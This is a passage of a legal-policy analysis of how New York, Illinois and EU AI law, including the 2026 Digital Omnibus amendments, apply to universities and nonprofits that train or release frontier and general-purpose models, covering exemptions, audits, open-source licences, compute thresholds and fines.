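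DIGIT could settle both questions by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes DFS's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. Section 1429 also lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements, and does not limit them to large frontier developers. In principle, DIGIT could require an institute with a frontier model and little revenue to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, which the statute does not require. California would need new legislation to do this. However, an institute that ignored DIGIT's requirement would face no penalty under section 1427. DIGIT also could not impose the requirement on a university doing exempt research.

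The state is also setting up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which could examine noncommercial models without any such rule. The centre, based at SUNY's Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Diario Libre reports that its interim directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia and that it will use Empire AI's computers. People from exempt universities will therefore help assess developers that are not exempt, although the centre could also test a Columbia model if its weights were public.

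### Illinois has no academic exemption

The enacted text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no exemption for universities or nonprofits. Its definition of "person" is almost identical to New York's and also ends with nongovernmental organisations. Northwestern and the University of Chicago are private and take in billions of dollars a year, so they would be large frontier developers if they trained a frontier model. The University of Illinois also takes in billions, but it would probably have no duties under the act because it is a state university.

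Illinois's SB 315 bases its revenue threshold on the developer's revenue, whether or not the model earned any of it. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) instead describes the law as applying to models that generate more than $500 million.

The table shows how the three state laws would probably treat noncommercial developers that each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and published the weights. It assumes that the universities have revenue above $500 million. "Large" means a large frontier developer, and "smaller" means a frontier developer with only the basic duties.

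| Developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private university in New York | Large | Exempt for academic research, otherwise large | Large |
| Private university in another state | Large | Large | Large |
| Independent nonprofit with $150 million a year | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| State university | Unsettled | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Foreign state institute | Unsettled | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

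National laboratories do not fit neatly into any row. The federal government owns Argonne, near Chicago, but a private contractor, UChicago Argonne LLC, manages it. The planned Solstice machine there could perform 10^26 operations within weeks. Illinois's list of persons includes limited liability companies, and the University of Chicago controls this one. If the contractor counted as the developer of a frontier model, the university's revenue would make the contractor a large developer. The Department of Energy could raise the serious objection that a state may not regulate work the federal government commissions at its own site.

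Illinois does exclude access given mainly for research from its definition of deployment. California and New York exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and Illinois adds "researching" to that list. A developer that shares a frontier model mainly for research therefore need not publish a transparency report in Illinois. Unlike New York's exemption, this exclusion depends on the purpose of the access rather than the institution, so it could help Ai2, Stanford or a company equally.

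It is unclear whether the exclusion covers weights that anyone may download. Ai2 could argue that research is the main purpose of its releases even if businesses also use them. The attorney general could answer that a licence permitting every use has no single main purpose. A research-only licence would make the developer's case much easier. Either way, the exclusion affects only deployment duties, so a large frontier developer would still need a framework and an audit, and every frontier developer would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

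Another difference in wording matters for laboratories that fine-tune other developers' models. New York repeats California's phrase "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the developer's own operations count. Illinois's shorter version covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which probably means the same thing but is less clear.

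As in the other states, the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Illinois protects employees of smaller developers better than New York does. It prohibits any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect other employees who report violations of the new law.

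### The yearly audit

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor once a year to check its compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the rule against misleading statements. Neither California nor New York requires this. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

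The auditor has to describe whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The audit does not test whether the model is dangerous. A university could therefore pass by following a modest framework, or fail because its researchers ignored an ambitious one.

The part about internal controls might require the largest changes at a university. The auditor must assess whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them the power to do so. In most universities, the professor who leads a project decides when to publish the results. If the framework required certain safety tests before release, someone such as the vice-president for research would need the authority to hold back the weights until the team had finished the tests. Some academics would see that as interference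 with their freedom to publish.

A developer that already publishes its data, code and training records would find it easier to give an auditor the required documents. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published reports, and a fully open project has few trade secrets to protect. But public records may not show how the team decided that a risk was acceptable, so a university developer would still need to keep minutes, test results and approvals.

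Finding an auditor could be harder. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage, because conventional audit firms may lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The act also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Universities own shares in companies their researchers founded, and their endowments invest in venture capital funds. One of those funds might hold a stake in an AI evaluation start-up without the research team knowing. The act does not define "financial interest" or set a minimum size, so a cautious university would check its investments before hiring an auditor.

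A person becomes a frontier developer when they start training a frontier model, so the timetable does not depend on finishing it. If a private university with enough revenue began a run on 1 March 2028, the audit duty would start on 30 May. Even at the optimistic rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 269 days using all of the Swiss supercomputer Alps, so a university with similar equipment could need an auditor months before it had a model to release.

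Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the university would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It would have to keep the full report for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Copies of an open model would stay in circulation after the university took down its download page, and the act does not specify whether the model would then still count as deployed.

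The number of audits is also uncertain for a university that trains one frontier model and then stops. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" such a model, with no end date. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains", so the university could argue that it stopped qualifying when training ended. The attorney general could reply that this reading would leave the deployment rules with little purpose, since deployment usually comes after training. Hospital and tuition income would keep the university above $500 million every year, so if the attorney general were right, a single research project could leave it paying for annual audits indefinitely.

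## The EU AI Act's exemptions for research, noncommercial release and open source

The EU AI Act has no revenue test for developers of general-purpose models. A university with billions in hospital income and an institute funded by donations have the same duties if they release the same model in the same way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

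A noncommercial developer has these duties only if it counts as a provider, falls outside the act's research exclusions, places its model on the market, and has a model general enough for the rules to apply. An open-source licence then removes some of the duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets most of these conditions. The Commission published them in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the act.

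### Public bodies as providers

The act's current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider broadly. Any individual, organisation or public body can be one if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model.

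This definition avoids most of the problems that the term "person" causes in the American laws. Providers can include ETH Zurich, TII, the University of California and a group of volunteers without a legal form, as EleutherAI once was. The act also applies to providers outside the EU, which is essential to its reach over noncommercial developers because Ai2, EleutherAI, MBZUAI, TII and the two Swiss universities are all based elsewhere.

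For joint projects, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider. More than a thousand researchers contributed to BLOOM, for example, but the company Hugging Face coordinated the project, so Hugging Face could owe the provider's duties for a largely academic model. Apertus has two lead universities, and either of them, or the two together, could be the provider. When a developer uploads a model to a repository that someone else runs, the developer is the provider, not the repository's owner.

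An institute could try to avoid the act by forbidding distribution and use of its model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if the exclusion is clear and unequivocal, the provider's duties pass to whoever later builds the model into a product for the EU market. Few open projects would want to do this, because it would also bar European researchers from using the model.

### Whether the research exclusions survive publication

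Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts a model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" of making it and putting it into service.

Article 2(8) exempts research and development done before a model is placed on the market. A university can therefore train a very large model, run experiments on it and let its own researchers study it without any obligations under the act. The act's Recital 25 links this exemption to freedom of science. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles.) The exemption ends once the model is placed on the market, so it covers a published model only if publication does not count as market placement.

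Article 2(6) has no such end point and could in principle cover a published model, but the word "sole" is an obstacle. Apertus, Olmo 3 and K2-V2 all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose, including running a commercial chatbot. Their developers could argue that the article concerns their own purpose in training the model, not what users later do with it. This argument would suit a model that a university trained to study, say, how language models memorise text. It would be harder to make for Apertus, which the Swiss team also presented as a foundation for business applications and which the telecommunications company Swisscom offers to its corporate customers.

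The article also uses the phrase "putting into service," which the act defines only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, not the models inside them. A court would have to decide what the phrase means for a file of model weights.

A research-only licence would support a university's claim under Article 2(6), but the European Commission does not accept such a licence as open source. If the claim failed and the release counted as placing the model on the market, the university would owe the full set of duties rather than the reduced set it would owe with a permissive licence.

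Recital 109 is more favorable to researchers than either article. It states that the duties for general-purpose models should be proportionate to the type of provider, and that people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply, though it encourages them to do so voluntarily. Unlike Article 2(6), it does not require research to be the only purpose. However, a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack. A court could use it to read Article 2(6) broadly, or to treat a university's release as noncommercial, but a developer could not safely rely on it alone. The guidelines cite Recital 109 only for its rule about modified models.

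### Free release and "commercial activity"

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. A free release can therefore be commercial, for example when a company gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service. But the supply must still be part of a commercial activity, and it is not obvious that a university's release is.

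The guidelines refer developers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product law. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which may include supply by nonprofit organisations. Whether it does depends on factors such as how regularly they supply the product, what kind of product it is and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should not, in principle, count as commercial.

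The Blue Guide was written with physical products in mind, such as toys at a charity sale, but its factors still separate some AI releases from others. A doctoral student who uploads one model with a thesis supplies it once, for scientific reasons. Ai2 supplies models regularly, even though it earns nothing from them. It has released several generations of Olmo with professional documentation and encourages others to build on them. The size and usefulness of a 32-billion-parameter model also make it look more like a commercial product than a hobbyist's experiment.

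The European Commission's guidelines list a first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository among their examples of placing a model on the market. Recital 97 likewise mentions direct download. Both passages describe how a model is supplied and do not address whether the supplier acts commercially, so they do not establish that every public release counts as market placement. The guidelines also require the examples to be read in line with the Blue Guide and call for a case-by-case assessment.

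The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is clearer than the AI Act on this point. Under one of its recitals, supplying open-source software without monetising it should not count as commercial activity. The AI Act has no equivalent. A university could cite the recital as evidence of how EU law generally understands "commercial activity". The Commission could reply that legislators knew how to exempt unpaid open-source releases and chose to give open-source models only a partial exemption.

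That partial exemption weakens the university's case but does not refute it. Even if free release by a nonprofit were always noncommercial, the exemption would still benefit companies that publish weights, so it does not prove that legislators meant to cover universities. A single release alongside a paper probably falls outside the act, but the act probably does cover a continuing programme that promotes its models to businesses. Apertus and Olmo are closer to such a programme than to a single release. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

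A university can also place a model on the market without publishing it, because the guidelines include internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU. A French university that used its own language model to screen admissions applications could therefore have a provider's duties even if nobody outside the university received the weights.

### The 10^23 mark

A general-purpose model must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to test, the European Commission uses an indicative criterion: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

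The Commission based its threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations on a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. It calculated the training compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and chose 10^23 as typical. Under the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

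The consultation draft of the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, partly on the basis of small models that academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research. In a footnote to the final guidelines, the Commission explains that it raised the threshold because it came to regard those models as unrepresentative of what the act should cover. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, at 5.7 × 10^22, was above the draft threshold but is below the final one.

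The footnote gives noncommercial developers some support because it shows that the Commission did not mean to target small academic models. But the Commission raised the threshold for all developers instead of exempting research groups, so larger noncommercial models such as Apertus and Olmo 3 still exceed it.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is also only an indication. A model above it is out of scope if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and the guidelines give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A weather model of the same size is out of scope both because it is narrow and because it generates neither language nor images. Many large scientific models at universities will fall outside the rules for these reasons. An unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could still be in scope, and such cases might become more common as developers learn to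 do more with less compute.

### What an open-source licence removes

Providers of general-purpose models have five main duties. A provider that releases its model as open source must meet only two of them, as long as the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Duty | Open-source model | Other general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Not required | Required |
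| Give information to developers who build the model into their own systems | Not required | Required |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU, if based outside it | Not required | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Required | Required |

The exemption depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, not on whether the developer is a nonprofit. The licence must let everyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer may require users to credit it, or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires permission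 above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence.

Several noncommercial releases would have trouble meeting these conditions. TII's licence for Falcon 180B requires separate permission to offer the model as a hosted service, which looks like one of the restrictions the European Commission rejects. BLOOM's licence prohibits a number of uses, including medical advice. BigScience included these prohibitions for ethical reasons, but the Commission might find some of them broader than safety requires. Both models came out before August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

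The developer must also publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture and information about its use, including its capabilities, limitations and what others need to integrate it. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code. A company that releases only what is required can therefore receive the same exemption as Ai2, which publishes nearly everything.

Finally, the developer must not monetise the model. The guidelines interpret monetisation broadly, to include charging for access, requiring users to buy support before they can use the model, and offering it only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Developers may still sell optional services, including premium versions with more features.

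These rules can favour a company over a university. University technology-transfer offices often give academics free use of software but charge businesses for a licence. The Commission names this arrangement, dual licensing, as a form of monetisation. A university that used it would lose the exemption even if it spent all the income on research, whereas a start-up that published the same model under Apache 2.0 and sold optional consulting would keep the exemption.

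Article 2(12) of the act, which is easy to confuse with this exemption, takes many open-source AI systems out of the act entirely. It applies to finished systems, not general-purpose models, so an institute that publishes weights cannot use it to avoid the two remaining duties.

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches those duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an institute with little turnover, the limit is €15 million, more than five times the estimated cost of training Olmo 3 32B. The fine must be proportionate, so an institute would be unlikely to face the maximum for a late summary. Still, the EU can fine a small nonprofit directly under its AI law, while the main penalties in the three American state laws apply only to large frontier developers.

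### Building on another developer's model

Universities fine-tune other people's models far more often than they train large ones from scratch. The act doesn't specify when modifying a model makes a developer a provider. The European Commission considers whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it treats the developer as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

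For Apertus 70B, the limit of a third of the original training compute is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what Ai2 used for Olmo 3 32B. At Olmo 3's rates, a laboratory could spend almost $4 million on modifying Apertus before reaching it. For Ai2's Tülu 3 405B, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used to train the original model. At Olmo 3's speed, the 256 chips that Ai2 used for post-training would have needed more than five years to reach that limit, so Ai2 is very unlikely to be the provider of Tülu 3 405B.

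Intern-S1-Pro is a closer case. The Shanghai laboratory built it on Alibaba's Qwen3, which took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and added between a quarter and a third of that amount over two rounds of training. On compute alone, the laboratory just avoids becoming a provider. But it also enlarged the model to a trillion parameters and trained it extensively in science, and the Commission could reasonably consider that a significant change in capabilities even though the compute criterion is not met.

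If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Publishing full training details therefore lets others modify a model much more before they become providers. Had the Swiss team kept its details secret, a laboratory modifying Apertus might have become a provider after spending about $60,000 instead of almost $4 million.

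Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model must document only the changes and the new training data. If the modified model is open source, most of that documentation is no longer required, but the provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary for the new data. The European Commission predicts in its published answers to common questions that most fine-tuning will never reach the limit.

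The limit applies only when an organisation other than the original provider trains the model further. If the original provider does the training, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. The Swiss team therefore has no new set of duties for Apertus 1.5, its update of Apertus 70B, but the team's copyright policy has to cover the added text.

### The documents for Apertus

The Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025, a month after the duties began. Alongside the weights, it posted two documents for the EU rules: a public summary of the training content and one based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is a voluntary set of measures that providers can use to show compliance.

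The summary fulfills one of the two duties that still apply to the provider of an open-source model. In the Commission's template, the provider reports how much data of each kind it used, which large public datasets it included, which websites most of its web text came from, and how it handled copyright. A company that keeps its data secret may be uncomfortable disclosing some of this. The Swiss team had used only openly available data and had published the code for rebuilding its dataset, so its summary revealed little that outsiders could not already find.

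The other remaining duty is the copyright policy. EU law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right, for example by using a website file to instruct crawlers not to collect the text. A provider's policy must include a way to identify and respect these reservations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues went further than many developers do. They checked which websites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' text, including pages collected years before the owners objected. They also gave copyright owners an address for complaints.

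A university might not always need to go so far. A separate rule in EU copyright law lets research organisations copy works for scientific research even if the owner objects. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied Germany's version of this rule to LAION, a nonprofit that compiles datasets for training image models. A university that relied on the rule would still need a copyright policy under the AI Act, but it could explain in the policy why certain reservations did not apply. This argument weakens once the university releases the model for commercial use, because the copying then arguably served more than research.

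The exemption probably relieved the Apertus team of the other three duties, but the team did much of the work anyway. Documentation for the authorities has to cover a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the technical report on Apertus discusses all of these. The model's download page tells other developers how to use it. The clearest benefit of the exemption is not having to appoint an authorised representative, which a Swiss university would otherwise have to do because Switzerland is outside the EU.

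The download form used when the team first published the weights on Hugging Face could have put the exemption in doubt, because it asked users for their name, country and affiliation. The European Commission treats requiring personal data as equivalent to monetisation, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain. The universities had no evident commercial motive, but they would also have needed to show that the form served security. A developer that wants to count its users would do better to make the questions optional.

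None of this proves that the Swiss team owed any duties. The team could have considered its release noncommercial and still published the documents, as Recital 109 encourages researchers to do. For a project that already records its data and methods, preparing a summary and a copyright policy costs far less than a legal dispute over the meaning of "commercial activity".

### Objections from open-source and research groups

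EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and the think tank Open Future published a joint paper in July 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act. They asked legislators to state clearly that collaborating on open-source components and posting them in public repositories would not by itself make someone subject to the act. They also wanted the research exclusion to allow limited testing in real-world conditions, since researchers often learn how a system behaves only when people use it.

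The groups got part of what they wanted. Under Recital 103, offering a model through an open repository is not in itself monetisation, so it does not disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption. But the act still treats direct download as a way to place a model on the market, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing. The guidelines resolve the groups' concern about who is responsible for a shared repository, but not their concern about noncommercial uploads.

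Other researchers argue that the exemption is too generous. In a 2024 paper on "open-washing", Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University assessed more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licences. They found many models advertised as open source offered little beyond their weights, and warned that a legal exemption based mainly on the licence would reward companies for calling a model open while hiding how they made it.

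The European Commission partly accepts the point. It acknowledges that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about training data or copyright compliance, and gives this as the reason open-source providers keep their duties on both. Its strict conditions also exclude some licences that companies describe as open, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, which requires businesses with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. But a summary of training content is much less informative than the data itself, and a project such as Olmo, which publishes its full dataset, gets no further relief for doing so.

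### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the definitions of provider and market placement, the two research exclusions or the open-source exemption. Its best-known amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, concludes that they rolled back nothing already in force.

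The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice, such as the one the Swiss team used, and so give it general validity throughout the EU. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but following one does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

Another amendment could affect noncommercial developers whose models end up in high-risk systems. Article 25(4) requires the maker of such a system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical help the maker needs. The European Parliament and Council amended the article to include AI models in the list of components. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a medical software company downloaded Apertus and built it into a high-risk product, the text would seem to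 require an agreement between the company and the Swiss universities, which might not know the company existed. Legislators probably did not want the publisher of a free model to have to negotiate with everyone who downloads it, and a court could avoid that result by holding that publishing weights does not "supply" them to any particular company. The provision will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system.

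## The EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold

An open-source licence no longer reduces a developer's duties once its model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The developer must meet all five ordinary duties and four more on safety and security. The duties don't depend on revenue or legal form, so a nonprofit with 30 staff has the same list as Google.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. Because capability is hard to measure, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. All of this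 assumes that the developer has placed, or plans to place, the model on the EU market, which is doubtful for some research releases.

### What counts towards 10^25

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the training behind any existing weights they started from. Intern-S1-Pro's total therefore includes the operations Alibaba used to train Qwen3, but it is still below the threshold. The compute for the Swiss team's updates to Apertus also adds up from one version to the next.

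Providers may leave out evaluations, red-teaming, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. But if a developer generates synthetic text for training, it must count the operations used to write that text, including text it later discards. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so the 6 in the usual formula becomes a 2. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, the count is

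2 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

or 14% of the threshold. The guidelines make an exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Read literally, this would let a fully open project lower its count by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission's reason for the exception is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which fits text that a developer found online better than text it wrote itself, so it might not accept the argument.

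An estimate of training compute need only be accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

The one-third rule for modifications also applies to a laboratory that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model, so the laboratory does not take on that model's duties merely because the cumulative compute exceeds 10^25. If the laboratory cannot know or estimate the original compute, its limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which would cost some $6 million at Olmo 3's rates. Few academic groups will spend that much on fine-tuning. Any that exceed the limit must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

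### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The Commission's guidelines expect providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. The notification consists of the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider reached it.

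The two-week period may start earlier for a public project than for a company. A university team has to apply for time on a national supercomputer and state how much it needs. Once the allocation committee approves a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the team can hardly claim not to know that its model will cross the threshold, even if training is months away.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. Suppose the Swiss team trained a successor to Apertus with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The team could submit actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced models. It would have a strong case because the comparison is with models at the time of notification, and xAI had already passed 10^26 operations in February 2025. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one would exceed it by only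 10%.

The procedure is still awkward for a small team. The provider must produce evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, so the Swiss team would have to start assessing systemic risks while it waited for the Commission's answer, for which Article 52 sets no deadline.

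If the Commission accepted the arguments, the systemic-risk duties would end on the day it informed the team. The team would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially. That could easily happen, since post-training can raise a model's scores a lot with little extra compute.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Annex XIII criteria reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, and the training compute, which may be indicated by estimated training cost, time or energy use. The Commission can therefore consider training cost, which California and New York abandoned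 as a test, as one piece of evidence, but the list does not include the developer's revenue.

The annex's criteria also include benchmark results and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test suits a company with customer accounts but is hard to apply to published weights.

Timing is a larger problem for open models. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. By then the weights may have been online for months, and it would be too late to withhold them. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

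No noncommercial model seems close to designation. Olmo 3 performs well for its compute, but the test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the leading companies' models are far ahead of it.

### The four duties once the weights are public

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page gives the text of the additional duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. Legislators wrote them for all providers, but a company that hosts its own model can do several things that an institute with 30 staff and published weights cannot.

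Evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company can test its model with the filters that customers will face, but an institute that publishes its weights has to assume that someone will fine-tune them to remove any refusals. A serious test would therefore remove the refusals from a copy and measure what it could do. A small language-model team is unlikely to employ the specialists in biology and computer security that this requires. Outside evaluators could help, though the European Commission acknowledges that their field is still developing and its methods may be inconsistent. Many more people can test the model after publication, but their results come too late to inform the decision to release it.

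Mitigation is harder still, because the institute cannot close a user's account or block a request. It has to build safeguards into the weights before release, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat material, but could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work near 10^25 operations. If filtering fails, the remaining option is to withhold the weights.

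The provider must keep track of relevant information about incidents and report it without undue delay. The guidelines cover any malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. As under SB 53, an institute that only publishes weights would mostly learn of incidents from other people. It could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

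The security duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the provider publishes them. Protecting them before then could be difficult on a shared supercomputer, where hundreds of researchers from other fields have accounts and the computing centre controls security instead of the model's developer.

### The code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers these duties in ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks, then gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. It must consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter sets deadlines for first reports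 of serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

The code's commitment to protect a model's weights is sensible for open models. It ends when the signatory makes the weights available for download, and it does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A public project well behind the best open models from companies would therefore have little to do under this commitment.

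The act's Recital 109 calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to comply. The code lets SMEs that sign it ask the AI Office for support, including with outside evaluation, but it has no separate, shorter chapter for them. Under the EU's usual definition, an SME must have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and a public body generally may not control 25% or more of it. An independent nonprofit could therefore qualify for this help, but a state institute of the same size probably could not.

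Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported, and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Ai2, EleutherAI, the Swiss AI Initiative, MBZUAI and TII do not appear to have signed, though the Swiss team used the code for its Apertus documents. A provider without a systemic-risk model may voluntarily adopt the safety commitments.

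Signing the code would have practical advantages for a noncommercial provider that crossed the threshold. Under the guidelines, the Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. Other providers have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code line by line, and may receive more requests for information and access. For a small team, that could be more work than following the code.

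### The €15 million ceiling

Fines for breaching these duties are also capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million at any turnover of €500 million or less, however small the developer is.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | €15 million | 300% |
| €30 million | €900,000 | €15 million | 50% |
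| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

This is almost the reverse of the American laws, whose main penalties spare small developers. Sorena's compliance guide *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that for most other violations of the Act, start-ups and small enterprises face the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. That rule is in Article 99. Article 101, which governs fines on providers of general-purpose models, has no equivalent. If it did, a small enterprise with €30 million in turnover would risk a fine of at most €900,000.

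The institute's protection comes instead from proportionality. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently before imposing a fine. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider made under the code. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These rules make an extreme fine unlikely, but the institute still has to guess the likely amount, whereas a lower ceiling would let its trustees plan for the worst case.

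The meaning of "turnover" for a university is also unclear. The word normally refers to income from selling goods and services. If state funding does not count, ETH Zurich's maximum fine might be €15 million instead of roughly €60 million.

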